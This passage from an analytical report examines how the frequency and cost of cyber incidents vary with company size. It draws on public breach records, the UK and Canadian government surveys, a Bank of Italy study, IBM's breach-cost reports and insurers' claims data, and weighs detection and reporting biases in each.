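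An insurer covering the whole group wants to count all ten incidents, but that total would mislead someone who wants to know whether a particular subsidiary's systems are safer than an independent company's.

Being well known may also raise a company's risk. David Severski, a data scientist at Cyentia, told Claims Journal that a growing organization becomes a more attractive target because more people think of it. But Cyentia acknowledges in a footnote to the 2020 edition that large firms might not suffer breaches more often, and that their breaches might just be far more likely to become known.

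*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), which uses an earlier version of the same database, notes that businesses tend to keep incidents quiet to protect their reputations. It adds that firms outside the United States face less strict disclosure deadlines. About 74% of the organizations in Cyentia's 2022 sample were American. If foreign firms enter the database mainly when they are large enough to make the news, the data will overstate how much incident rates rise with company size.

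Unequal recording could explain the whole 1,170-fold gap only if the database captured fewer than one in a thousand incidents at the smallest firms, even assuming it captured every incident at the largest. That is conceivable for minor incidents, such as an infected computer at a small shop that nobody outside hears about. It is harder to believe for incidents that stop a business from operating or expose its customers' data, although nobody has measured the share of incidents recorded.

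*Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), which analyzes a survey of Canadian businesses instead of public records, finds that large firms were 5.7 percentage points more likely than small ones to have had an incident, while medium-sized firms were no more likely. This resembles Cyentia's modeled probabilities, which stay fairly flat until firms become large. The Canadian model also controls for industry and technology, and it links cloud storage to a higher chance of an incident. If large firms use more cloud storage, the model may count part of their added risk under technology instead of size, in which case 5.7 points would understate the full difference between large and small firms.

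### A narrowing gap

Around 2009, the multiples were 3,600 for the largest firms and 0.24 for the smallest, a ratio of 15,000 to 1. By 2024, the ratio had fallen to 1,170 to 1. With the same assumed revenues as before, the exponent fell from 0.91 to 0.67.

The multiples compare each tier with the average firm, so a rise in incidents among small firms lowers large firms' multiples even if large firms have as many incidents as before. Total recorded incidents grew from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024. If the number of firms had stayed the same, the figures would imply about 15 times as many recorded incidents per firm in the smallest tier and only about 15% more in the largest. The gap would then have narrowed mostly because incidents rose at small firms.

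The probability model shows the largest firms' risk falling, but Cyentia gives two different accounts of the change. In the key findings, the risk fell by 50% for companies above $100 billion in revenue and more than doubled for firms under $1 billion. Later in the study, the fall is a third, and the risk more than doubled for firms under $100 million. If small firms' risk exactly doubled, the gap narrowed by a factor of three if large firms' risk fell by a third, or four if it fell by half. The present gap of 5.8 times would then have been about 17 or 23 times at the start.

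A company's chance of having any incident can fall while the total number of incidents stays steady if incidents become more concentrated in a few companies. Growth in the number of companies could also help explain the difference.

Cyentia says its data can't explain the trend and offers three guesses. Criminals may have moved to attacking many easy targets. Small firms may have adopted digital technology faster than they could defend it, while large firms' security budgets kept pace. Regulation may have forced large companies to strengthen their systems. All three are plausible and could operate together.

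Better recording of small incidents could produce the same trend. Cyentia attributes part of the early rise in recorded incidents to disclosure laws and suspects that these laws also explain a growing number of accidental disclosures with small losses. If the laws brought more small firms' incidents into the record, the gap would narrow without any change in security. Inflation may also contribute. Cyentia adjusts losses for inflation but doesn't mention adjusting its revenue tiers. If the tiers are fixed in dollars, inflation has pushed some companies past $100 billion and into the top tier, where they may lower the average rate.

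The latest figures are also the least certain, because incidents can take months or years to become public. Cyentia warns that these delays can cause large swings in each tier's share at the end of the series. When it counted incidents for the last quarter of 2024 using Feedly, a service that monitors current reports of attacks, it found over 3,500, enough to erase an apparent drop in its main data. Later editions may revise the 620 and 0.53, since both come from the end of the series.

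### How intruders get in

Intruders' methods also vary with revenue. Cyentia classifies them with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and compares firms with revenue under $100 million, from $100 million to $10 billion, and above $10 billion. Logging in through a valid account, often with a stolen password, is the most common method in all three groups. Across all sizes, it was used in 43% to 60% of incidents with a known entry technique over the past decade. In recent years its share has fallen among firms below $10 billion and risen sharply among larger ones. This may be because large companies have closed more of the technical routes in, but they also have more accounts to protect.

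Phishing and attacks on public-facing applications, such as websites, make up a larger share of incidents at firms with under $100 million in revenue, and the share falls as revenue rises. Attacks on web applications have increased sixfold among smaller firms. Like Verizon's ransomware figures, these are shares of incidents, not rates, so large firms may still experience more of both types of attack.

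Intruders exploit a trusted relationship, such as a supplier's access to the company's network, in a larger share of incidents at large organizations than at small ones. Cyentia attributes this difference to large organizations' many suppliers. The share at large organizations has also doubled. Cyentia's category is broader than MITRE's and includes some misuse by insiders and contractors, but insider misuse has become less common in the data overall, so suppliers are the likelier cause of the increase.

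In an earlier study with the security company SecurityScorecard, Cyentia found that 99% of the Global 2000, a list of very large companies, were connected to recently breached suppliers. Having such a supplier therefore can't explain why some large companies suffer incidents and others don't. The difference could be how much access each supplier has, but Cyentia's data on entry methods don't include this.

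## The UK government's survey: asking a representative sample

Verizon and Cyentia both start with known incidents, so they need a separate denominator to calculate a rate. The UK government surveys a random sample of businesses about the past year, including those that had no incidents, so the share reporting a breach or attack is already a rate. In the 2025/2026 survey, 42% of the smallest businesses and 69% of the largest had identified a breach or attack. That gap is far narrower than the ones in public records, and part of it may be due to large businesses noticing more of their incidents.

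### How the sample works

Ipsos, a research company, interviewed 2,112 businesses for the government between August and December 2025, almost all by telephone. Interviewers asked to speak to the senior person with the most responsibility for cyber security. According to the UK government's technical report, the survey covers whole companies rather than individual offices. It leaves out sole traders, government bodies and businesses with no IT or online presence.

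Large businesses make up about 1% of UK employers, so a simple random sample of 2,112 would contain around twenty of them. Ipsos therefore sampled larger businesses at a higher rate, then weighted the answers to restore each group's true share. The weighting reduces precision somewhat, so the 2,112 interviews give estimates about as precise as 1,376 unweighted ones would.

| Size | Employees | Interviews | Share of interviews | Share after weighting | Margin of error |
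|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 1 to 9 | 1,154 | 55% | 81% | ±3.1 points |
| Small | 10 to 49 | 507 | 24% | 16% | ±4.7 points |
| Medium | 50 to 249 | 296 | 14% | 3% | ±6.1 points |
| Large | 250 or more | 155 | 7% | 1% | ±8.5 points |

The margins are for answers near 50%, at the 95% confidence level. They are smaller for rarer answers. For example, when 10% of large businesses say yes, the margin is ±5.1 points.

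These margins are valid only if the businesses that took part resemble those that didn't. Only 7% of the businesses in the sample completed an interview, or 13% after adjusting for unusable and ineligible records, compared with an adjusted 27% in 2020. A low response rate doesn't prove that the results are biased, but the government suspects, without direct evidence, that businesses with serious incidents may be less willing to take part. If this reluctance is greater among large businesses, the survey understates the difference between sizes.

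Verizon would class many of the survey's large businesses as small, because its cutoff is 1,000 employees instead of 250. Ipsos recorded which businesses had 1,000 or more, but the government doesn't report their results separately. We therefore can't use the survey to check whether risk climbs among very large companies, where most of the rise in Cyentia's probabilities occurs.

### Attacks and crimes by size

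The UK government reports two main measures. The first, "breach or attack", includes mere attempts, such as a fraudulent email that reaches a member of staff. The second, cyber crime, is narrower because it excludes accidents and attacks that software stopped. Phishing counts as a crime only if an employee engaged with the message, for example by opening an attachment, or if the sender had tailored it to the organization, even just by naming the business or one of its staff.

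| In the past 12 months | Micro | Small | Medium | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% | 43% |
| Any cyber crime | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% | 19% |

Large businesses were 1.6 times as likely as micro businesses to report an attack and 2.8 times as likely to report a crime. For attacks, the only clear increase is between small and medium businesses. The differences between micro and small, and between medium and large, are within the margins of error. Charities show a similar pattern by income. Among those with less than £100,000 a year, 22% reported an attack and 10% a crime, compared with 57% and 34% of those with £500,000 or more.

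Even so, multiplying each group's crime rate by its share of employers shows that micro businesses make up about 70% of all business victims and large businesses about 2%.

Every large business has at least 28 times as many employees as any micro business, so the scaling exponent between the two groups can't exceed 0.15 for attacks or 0.31 for crimes. Most estimates from public records were higher, between 0.5 and 0.7, partly because the survey's percentages count victims rather than attacks.

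The number of crimes per victim could therefore change how crime scales with business size. A third of business victims had one crime in the year, but 5% had 100 or more, and the average was 19. Those counts cover businesses of all sizes. If large victims had ten times as many crimes each as micro victims, large businesses would have 28 times as many crimes per firm as micro businesses. That would be an exponent of about 0.6, assuming a typical large business has 250 times the staff of a typical micro one.

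### Setting phishing aside

Phishing affected 88% of the businesses that identified any attack, and 51% of them experienced no other kind of attack. The government estimates that UK businesses suffered 5.19 million cyber crimes in the year, all but about 70,000 of them phishing.

This makes the headline figures a poor guide to serious compromises. One large business told interviewers that it blocks over 1,000 phishing attempts a week. Yet 62% of businesses reported no phishing, and it is hard to believe that they all went a year without receiving a fraudulent email. Many respondents probably didn't see the messages or didn't think them worth mentioning.

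Other kinds of attack are rarer, and for most of them the difference by size is wider:

| Type of breach or attack | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 38% | 60% | 63% |
| Impersonation of the business or its staff | 12% | 38% | 47% |
| Viruses or other malware | 7% | 12% | 23% |
| Denial of service | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| Ransomware | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Unauthorized access by staff, including accidents | 1% | 3% | 6% |

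Outsiders gained unauthorized access to files or networks at 3% of large businesses and 1% of businesses overall. Rounding matters with percentages this small, so the true ratio for ransomware could be anywhere from about 4 to 15, even before accounting for sampling error.

The most useful figure for serious incidents is probably the rate of cyber crime other than phishing. In 2025/2026 it was 6% for large businesses, 4% for medium ones and 3% overall. But 6% is only about nine of the 155 large businesses surveyed, and the rate for large businesses was 15% a year earlier and 16% the year before that. The fall is bigger than chance would usually produce, and the government doesn't explain it. Over the three years, the rate averaged about 12% for large businesses and 3% overall, nearly a fourfold difference.

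These figures also allow a rough check on public records. If businesses take in around $200,000 per employee, most of the survey's medium businesses fall in Cyentia's tier of $10 million to $100 million in revenue, and a large business with 1,000 employees falls in the next tier up. Cyentia's lower-bound incident rate is 4.7 times as high in that upper tier as in the lower one. In the UK survey, non-phishing crime was only 1.5 times as common among large businesses as among medium ones in the latest year, and 1.9 times the year before. Public records therefore seem to miss a larger share of incidents at medium businesses than at large ones, and so to exaggerate the effect of size, at least in this range. The comparison is loose because the two sources cover different countries and years, and Cyentia also counts accidents and outages.

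### How detection could produce the gap

Even a random-sample survey depends on businesses noticing their incidents and admitting to them. Suppose that intruders compromise 20% of large businesses and 20% of small ones. Large businesses detect and report 90% of the cases, and small ones 30%. The survey then finds

- large businesses: 20% × 0.9 = 18%
- small businesses: 20% × 0.3 = 6%

Large businesses appear to face three times the risk when the true risk is the same.

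A smaller difference in detection than this could explain the actual gaps. To account for the whole gap in cyber crime, micro businesses would have to notice and report crimes about 35% as often as large ones do. For attacks of any kind, the figure is 61%. Both figures are plausible, and the government suggests that smaller businesses may report fewer attacks because they have less sophisticated monitoring.

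Detection matters most for rare and quiet intrusions. If a business has a 30% chance of noticing each attack, independently of the others, it has an 83% chance of noticing at least one of five attacks in a year and answering yes. If it suffers only one attack, that chance is 30%. Monitoring may therefore make little difference to whether a heavily attacked business reports anything, but it may greatly increase the chance that someone discovers a single theft of files.

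Results for the information and communication industry fit this account. Its businesses presumably have more technical staff than most, and 63% of them identified an attack, compared with 43% of all businesses. Their rate of cyber crime was 22%, against 19% overall, as one would expect if they noticed more attacks without suffering many more successful ones. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only 81 businesses and the industry's cyber crime rate was 43% a year earlier.

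Some evidence also suggests that part of the gap is real. Ransomware is hard to miss because the attacker has to demand money, and in a business with five employees, everyone will know that the files are locked. If poor detection explained the whole gap, the difference by size should be small for ransomware, but it is one of the widest in the survey. However, the ransomware figures include devices that attackers only targeted, and a business without monitoring could miss a failed attempt. Non-phishing crime is a better test because it excludes attacks that software stopped, and large businesses still report more of it.

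Large businesses also have more people who can make a mistake. If a business with five employees has a 17% chance of suffering a cyber crime, and each employee adds the same independent risk, a business with 50 employees would have an 84% chance. The survey finds 24% for businesses with 10 to 49 employees and 41% for those with 50 to 249. Extra staff clearly add far less risk than that, but even a small part of the effect would produce the gap. Technology such as cloud computing, which *Understanding cyber risk drivers and impacts on firms* linked to attacks, can also widen the gap.

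### The Bank of Italy's correction

In *Cyber attacks*, Biancotti (2017) tried to estimate how many attacks firms miss or conceal. She used a 2016 Bank of Italy survey of a random sample of 4,271 firms with at least 20 employees, excluding those in finance, health care and education. The Bank asked how many attacks each firm had suffered in the past year, counting only those that affected its systems or data, even briefly.

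About 30% of firms reported at least one attack. The rate hardly rose with firm size, but large firms were much more likely to leave the question unanswered. Biancotti therefore corrected separately for attacks that firms failed to notice and attacks they noticed but did not disclose.

Nobody had measured the firms' ability to detect attacks, so she needed a substitute. The same survey included a question about the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a proposed trade agreement between the United States and the European Union that was often in the news at the time. Respondents who had never heard of it were less likely to report an attack. She took this as a sign that they knew little about cyber threats either, and discarded their answers if they had reported no attacks. She then estimated each of these firms' chance of an attack from its size, region, industry, exports and a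 few other characteristics, and used a random draw to decide whether to count it as a victim. She averaged five such draws to reduce the influence of chance.

For the second correction, she counted as a victim every firm that had not answered the question about attacks, because firms skipped it 3.6 times as often as a question about who handled their cyber security. Among the largest firms, the ratio was over five.

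The middle columns below show how many percentage points each correction adds, calculated from her results.

| Employees | Reported an attack | Added for undetected attacks | Added for firms that didn't answer | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 49 | 29.2% | 5.9 | 7.6 | 42.7% |
| 50 to 199 | 31.3% | 6.0 | 11.1 | 48.4% |
| 200 to 499 | 36.7% | 1.4 | 17.9 | 56.0% |
| 500 or more | 34.8% | 2.1 | 25.9 | 62.8% |

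After both corrections, firms with 500 or more employees are about 1.5 times as likely as those with 20 to 49 to have suffered an attack, compared with 1.2 times in the raw data. The corrections therefore widen the gap, whereas one would expect them to narrow it if large firms merely noticed more attacks.

Almost all of the widening depends on the second correction. With only the first, the rates for the smallest and largest firms would be 35% and 37%. The second correction is also open to doubt, because the questionnaire combined "I don't know" and "I refuse to answer" into a single option. The respondents were typically executives or administrative staff with a broad knowledge of the business, and in a large company some of them may not have known how many attacks there had been.

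Another option is to assume that firms that didn't answer were attacked as often as firms of the same size that did, which seems more plausible than assuming that all of the silent firms were attacked or that none were. Applying this to her figures after the first correction gives 38% for the smallest firms and 50% for the largest, a ratio of 1.3.

The first correction implies that the smallest firms reported about 83% of the attacks they would have reported with better awareness, and the largest about 94%. That gap is much smaller than the one between 30% and 90% in the example above. But ignorance of a trade agreement can't identify every firm with poor monitoring, and Biancotti had to estimate the missing attacks from those that firms had reported. The method can't account for intrusions that no firm would notice. She also acknowledges that most of the differences in the size of the corrections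 result from how she constructed them.

### Other official surveys

Statistics Canada runs a similar survey with a much higher response rate, 71% of a sample of 12,462 businesses. *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024) reports that 16% of businesses were affected by an incident. The UK headline figure is higher mainly because it includes attacks that did no harm. Only 19% of the UK businesses with a breach or attack reported a negative outcome such as a loss of money or data, or about 8% of all UK businesses.

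| Survey measure | What counts | Smallest firms covered | All firms | Large firms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, breaches or attacks | Any attack noticed, even a failed one | 1 employee | 43% | 69% | 1.6 |
| UK government, cyber crime | Attacks that got through, plus tailored phishing | 1 employee | 19% | 48% | 2.5 |
| Statistics Canada | Incidents with an impact | 10 employees | 16% | 30% | 1.9 |
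| Biancotti, uncorrected | Attacks with any effect | 20 employees | 30% | 35% | 1.2 |

Large firms are those with at least 250 employees in the British and Canadian surveys and at least 500 in the Italian one. The ratios are not strictly comparable, because a survey that leaves out the smallest firms tends to show a smaller difference. Still, large firms have the higher rate on every measure.

The Canadian gap between large businesses and all businesses narrowed between 2021 and 2023, as the rate for large businesses fell by seven points and the overall rate fell from 18% to 16%. Controlling for industry and technology may shrink it further. The rate for large firms is 14 points higher than the rate for all firms in these figures, but only 5.7 points higher than the rate for small firms in the model from *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security*.

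Statistics Canada also asked about reports to the police, which help show how much the reporting filter varies with size. Among businesses that suffered an incident, 16% of large ones and 12% of small ones had reported to the police. The difference is modest, and most incidents at businesses of every size were not reported to the police. Public disclosures may vary more with size than police reports do.

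A Canadian survey without a random sample found a much higher rate. The Canadian Internet Registration Authority questioned 503 people who make cyber security decisions and found that four in ten of their organizations had suffered an attack in the past year, according to CityNews' *Canadian firms say cybersecurity budgets falling short as attacks grow* (2026). The broader wording could explain much of the difference from 16%, as could the choice of respondents, since many small businesses have nobody in such a role. CityNews adds that no margin of error applies to an online survey of this kind, so we can't tell how far its result is from the true rate.

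Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, uses the broadest definition. EUbusiness' *21.5pct of EU enterprises had ICT security incidents in 2023* (2025) gives its latest overall figure, but most of those incidents were not attacks. EU Reporter puts the share of enterprises with outages caused by hardware or software failures at 18.0%. For 2021, CBN's *Cyprus Registers One Of The Lowest Shares In ICT Security Problems* reports that such failures caused outages at 18.7% of enterprises, while outside attacks caused them at 3.5%. Comparing large and small firms by Eurostat's total would therefore mostly measure how often their hardware or software fails. The definition in Statistics Netherlands' *Cyber incidents caused by attacks from outside* is better suited to comparing breach rates, because it covers only outside attacks that had adverse consequences for the firm.

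Eurostat's results also vary between countries, from 11.5% of enterprises in Austria to 42.2% in Finland. This 3.7-fold difference is larger than the one between large and micro businesses on either of the UK's main measures. Finnish firms may have more trouble with their systems, but it seems more likely that they notice and count incidents that Austrian firms overlook. If habits of noticing and counting can differ that much between two countries, they could also differ between firms with their own security team and firms without one.

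## What a breach costs at small and large organizations

Surveys of whether businesses had a breach don't distinguish minor breaches from ruinous ones. Cost is the usual measure of severity. Breaches cost large organizations more dollars than small ones, but a smaller share of their revenue. In the best-known study, the dollar cost for large organizations is less than twice that for small ones. In two sets of insurance claims it is more than thirty times as high, partly because the study leaves out the largest breaches.

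### How IBM calculates its average

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the global average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, up 12% in a year and the highest on record. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews. IBM, which sells security products and services, pays for the study and analyzes the results. The report covers 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson.

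IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) bases its cost estimates on interviews rather than on organizations' accounts. Ponemon recruits organizations that have already had a breach, and for the 2025 edition it held 3,470 interviews at 600 of them, about six at each. For each type of direct cost, interviewees mark a point on a line between a lower and an upper limit, which keeps exact figures confidential and persuades more organizations to take part. They estimate indirect costs separately. Ponemon then assigns the costs to four activities, an approach called activity-based costing.

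| Activity | Examples | Average cost, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Forensic investigation, audits, crisis management | $1.47 million |
| Lost business | Downtime, departing customers, damaged reputation | $1.38 million |
| Post-breach response | Help desks, credit monitoring, legal costs, fines | $1.20 million |
| Notification | Letters to the people affected, dealings with regulators | $0.39 million |

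This approach includes costs that are never invoiced, such as staff time spent on an investigation. But it relies on memory and judgement, and Ponemon has to extrapolate the value of lost customers. If every organization gets the same number line, the largest also can't report a cost above its upper limit, which would shrink the reported gap between large and small organizations.

The study can't give a breach rate, because every organization in it has had a breach. Ponemon could still find 600 victims if breaches became ten times rarer. The mix of sizes in the sample doesn't show which sizes of organization are breached most often either, since Ponemon recruits organizations that resemble those of earlier years in headcount, industry and size of breach. If breaches at small firms doubled, the proportion of small firms in the study would hardly change.

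IBM warns that nobody can calculate margins of error for its figures, because Ponemon didn't draw the sample scientifically. It also believes the sample leans towards organizations with mature privacy or security programs. Such programs are probably unusual among small firms, so this bias may distort their results more than those of large firms. IBM also defines a breach loosely, including events that only potentially put data at risk.

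### The time to find and contain a breach

According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the organizations studied took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 more to contain it, for a total of 247 days, up from 241 a year earlier. When an intruder causes the breach, the time between entry and detection is called dwell time. The true average time to identify a breach is probably longer than 183 days, because the study can't include breaches that nobody has found.

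Breaches identified and contained in less than 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, while those that took longer cost $5.65 million. SecureWorld attributes the difference almost entirely to speed, but a large or complicated breach would take longer to resolve and cost more even if speed itself saved nothing.

Baker Donelson reports that breaches of data stored in several places took the longest in the 2026 edition, at 256 days. Large organizations presumably store more of their data this way, which would slow them down, but they also have more people to look for intruders. An average across organizations of all sizes can't show which effect is stronger.

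### IBM's costs by headcount

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2023* (2023), which covers breaches between March 2022 and March 2023, appears to have the latest breakdown by headcount. The global highlights of the 2024 and 2025 editions don't include one.

| Employees | 2021 edition | 2022 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 | $2.95 million | $2.92 million | $3.31 million |
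| 500 to 1,000 | $2.61 million | $2.71 million | $3.29 million |
| 1,001 to 5,000 | $4.05 million | $4.06 million | $4.87 million |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | $5.10 million | $5.18 million | $4.33 million |
| 10,001 to 25,000 | $5.47 million | $5.56 million | $5.46 million |
| More than 25,000 | $5.28 million | $5.69 million | $5.42 million |

In the 2023 edition, a breach cost the largest organizations 1.6 times as much as it cost the smallest, although the largest had at least 50 times as many employees. The cost per employee was at most $217 at the largest organizations and at least $6,600 at the smallest.

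IBM emphasizes that costs rose considerably at smaller organizations between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 edition covered 553 organizations, an average of about 92 per size group, so a few expensive breaches could noticeably change a group's average. This may explain the drop from $5.18 million to $4.33 million among organizations with 5,001 to 10,000 employees. The broad pattern is more reliable, since organizations with over 1,000 employees had higher costs than smaller ones in all three editions.

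The gap is probably narrow mainly because IBM's 2023 averages leave out breaches of more than about 102,000 records. Few small firms could have a breach much larger than that, but a large company can lose tens of millions of records. IBM estimates the cost of breaches of a million records or more separately, with a simulation based on just 20 companies. The table therefore compares only the cost of moderate breaches at small and large organizations.

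### Losses by revenue in public records

The Cyentia Institute's figures are in 2024 dollars and include the largest losses. The 95th percentile in the table is the loss that one incident in twenty exceeds.

| Annual revenue | Median loss | 95th percentile | 95th percentile as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million | 25 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $466,700 | $12.3 million | 26 |
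| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million | 34 |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million | 121 |

The median loss is about six times as high for the largest organizations as for the smallest, and the 95th-percentile loss is 29 times as high. Size therefore matters much more for the worst incidents than for ordinary ones. A stolen laptop may cost a multinational little more than it costs a small firm, but the multinational has far more data to lose and business to interrupt.

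Losses are a smaller share of revenue in the top group than in the bottom one. Every firm in the top group takes in at least 100 times as much as any firm in the bottom group, which outweighs even a 29-fold increase in losses. A loss of $357,000 is at least 0.36% of annual revenue for a firm in the bottom group, while $2.2 million is at most 0.022% for a firm in the top one. At the 95th percentile, the loss is at least 9.1% of revenue in the bottom group and at most 2.7% in the top one.

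One reason is that some costs barely depend on the victim's size. A $100,000 forensic investigation would be 2% of annual revenue for a firm that brings in $5 million and 0.0002% for one that brings in $50 billion. Another reason is that an attack on a large company may affect only one division, so the company can often keep most of its business running, whereas a firm with one office and one server may have to stop work altogether.

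But central systems can make a large company as easy to halt as a small one. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), from a large insurer, describes an August 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that stopped production in Britain, Slovakia, Brazil and China for five weeks.

Sources disagree widely about how bad the worst losses are. In Cyentia's data, the worst 5% of losses exceed the victim's annual revenue. Verizon's *Cybersecurity insights for SMBs* (2026), which draws on about 70,000 insurance claims in its 2026 Breach Impact Study, reports that small and medium businesses lost more than 7% of their revenue in the worst 2.5% of cases. Cyentia's threshold is therefore at least 14 times as high, even though Verizon's covers only the most extreme 2.5% of cases.

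The most likely explanation is that public records rarely include the cost of minor incidents. Most incidents in Cyentia's data have no recorded loss, and those that do often involve a lawsuit or a regulatory filing. Insurers, by contrast, record every claim they pay, including small ones.

The Cyentia Institute's loss figures also depend heavily on the source. The median loss for 2024 was $950,000 in its main data, but $28.5 million, or 30 times as high, among incidents that Feedly found in current reports, mostly from the media. Because small losses are missing at companies of every size, both the $357,000 and the $2.2 million may be too high, and it is not known which is further off.

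### Insurance claims at small and large firms

NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. NetDiligence, which runs a risk management platform for the insurance industry, attributes 98% of the claims to firms with less than $2 billion in annual revenue. That figure seems to include the 32% of claims where the victim's revenue is unknown, since firms known to be below $2 billion account for only 66%. Among claims with known revenue, the smaller firms' share is about 97%, so the 98% figure would still be roughly right unless the unknown group contained an unusual number of large firms.

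| | Revenue under $2 billion | Revenue of $2 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue | $108 million | $12.5 billion |
| Average cost of an incident | $325,000 | $11.9 million |
| Claims of $5 million or more | 66 of 8,936 (0.7%) | 56 of 235 (24%) |

A claim from a large firm was 32 times as likely to reach $5 million as a claim from a smaller one. Large firms made fewer than 3% of the claims in the table's last row, but 46% of the claims for $5 million or more. They accounted for 51% of total costs, according to Accounting Today's *Large orgs represent only 2% of cyber claims, but 51% of costs*.

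A threshold of $5 million is 4.6% of the smaller firms' average revenue but 0.04% of the larger firms'. For an average large firm, a loss equal to 4.6% of revenue would be about $580 million.

The average breach cost is 37 times as high at large firms as at small ones, while average revenue is 116 times as high, so cost scales with revenue to the power of about 0.76. The average cost is roughly 0.3% of revenue for the smaller firms and 0.1% for the larger. Large losses strongly affect the larger firms' average, which was $4.9 million in 2024 alone.

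Judging by the claims, IBM's average of $3.31 million for organizations with fewer than 500 employees is probably far above the cost of a typical breach at a small firm. NetDiligence's average for firms with $108 million in revenue is a tenth of that. Such a firm would have about 540 employees, at $200,000 in revenue per employee. Claims include cheaper events, such as fraudulent bank transfers, but even ransomware claims averaged only $631,000. IBM's average is higher partly because it counts lost business and excludes breaches of fewer than about 2,200 records. Lost business was only 29% of IBM's overall average in 2023, so it can't account for most of the difference.

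### Who buys insurance, and who bears the first loss

NetDiligence counts claims, not policies, so its 98% has the same weakness as Verizon's 94%. If firms under $2 billion held 98% of the policies, smaller and larger firms would make claims at the same rate. If they held 99.5%, larger firms would make claims about four times as often as smaller ones.

Claims data leaves out firms without insurance. Some small firms can't afford a policy, and some very large ones prefer to pay for their own losses. Insurers may also turn away applicants with weak security. If the uninsured small firms are worse defended than the insured ones, claims data will make small firms look safer than they are. The bias could also go the other way, because firms that expect a breach have more reason to buy insurance.

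Deductibles distort the comparison too. A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything, and large firms usually accept higher ones. Suppose a large firm and a small firm each have ten incidents:

- The large firm has eight incidents costing $200,000 each, one costing $3 million and one costing $12 million. Its deductible is $1 million.
- The small firm has eight incidents costing $20,000 each, one costing $300,000 and one costing $1.2 million. Its deductible is $10,000.

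The large firm's average cost per incident is $1.66 million, ten times the small firm's $166,000. But if firms report only the incidents that exceed their deductible, the large firm makes two claims and the small firm makes ten. The average claimed incident then costs $7.5 million at the large firm and $166,000 at the small one, a 45-fold difference. Claims data would therefore understate the number of incidents at the large firm by a factor of five and greatly overstate their average cost.

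When deductibles differ by organization size, total cost (the number of claims multiplied by their average cost) is more reliable than either figure alone. The large firm's two claims, for example, account for $15 million of its $16.6 million in losses.

### Claims per policy

Insurers know how many policies they have sold, so they can calculate a claim rate. Chubb breaks its rates down by policyholder revenue. The last column shows Chubb's American claim rates for 2025 multiplied by the average cost of a claim.

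| Annual revenue | Claims per 100 policies | Average claim | Yearly cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 1.39 | $142,000 | $2,000 |
| $100 million to $999 million | 5.22 | $759,000 | $40,000 |
| $1 billion or more | 9.95 | $4.43 million | $441,000 |

The largest firms made claims about seven times as often as the smallest, and their average claim was 31 times as high, so their yearly cost per policy was about 220 times as high.

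Chubb doesn't give its clients' typical revenues. If they are $20 million in the smallest group and $5 billion in the largest, the exponent is about 0.36 for the claim rate and 0.62 for the size of a claim. These add up to 0.98, so the cost per policy would grow almost in proportion to revenue. If the typical small client takes in only $5 million, the sum falls to 0.78, and large firms would cost the insurer less per dollar of revenue than small ones. The exponent for the claim rate is between the low estimates from the UK survey and the higher ones from public records.

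These rates can change quickly. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that claims from the largest firms fell from about 15 per 100 policies in 2024 to roughly 10 in 2025, while their average claim nearly doubled. Chubb attributes the higher costs to business interruption and litigation. Higher deductibles would also produce fewer and larger claims, but there is no direct evidence that large clients accepted them. Because there were fewer claims, the yearly cost per policy rose by only about 31%.

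Coalition (2026), an insurer with over 100,000 policyholders in five countries, reports a similar pattern. Businesses with more than $100 million in revenue made claims five times as often as smaller ones, and their average loss was $268,000. Coalition's overall claim rate was 1.54%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). If 5% of its policyholders have more than $100 million in revenue, the rates would be about 6.4% for them and 1.3% for the rest, close to Chubb's rates for medium and small American firms.

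Both insurers have a commercial interest in these reports. Chubb uses its report to promote its cyber policies and advice. Coalition sells security monitoring and incident response alongside its insurance. Its *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) argues that higher security spending hasn't made businesses safer and presents Coalition's own combination of insurance and security services as the answer. Insurers need accurate claim counts to set their prices, so the counts are probably sound, but the insurers' explanations for falling losses deserve more suspicion because they tend to credit the insurer.

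### How lawsuits affect the claim rate

Chubb's figures outside the United States show that a claim rate doesn't measure breaches alone. Chubb uses lower revenue cutoffs there than in the United States, so small firms have up to $10 million in revenue and large ones have at least $500 million. The rates in the next table are claims per 100 policies in 2025.

| Region | Small | Medium | Large | Large relative to small |
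|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.39 | 5.22 | 9.95 | 7.2 |
| Europe and the UK | 1.58 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 0.29 | 1.34 | 14.22 | 49 |

In Europe and the UK, large firms made claims barely more often than small ones. Chubb says this is largely because few people there sue over breaches and privacy. Small American and European firms made claims at similar rates, and Chubb infers that they are about equally likely to be attacked. If Chubb is right, much of the gap between large and small American firms comes from lawyers choosing defendants who can pay.

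Some of these lawsuits don't involve an intruder. In one of Chubb's cases, a medium-sized company with a subscription website used a tracking pixel, a piece of code that sent users' identities to third parties. Several law firms made thousands of demands under a California law against intercepting communications, and the claims settled for around $6.5 million, more than most breaches cost.

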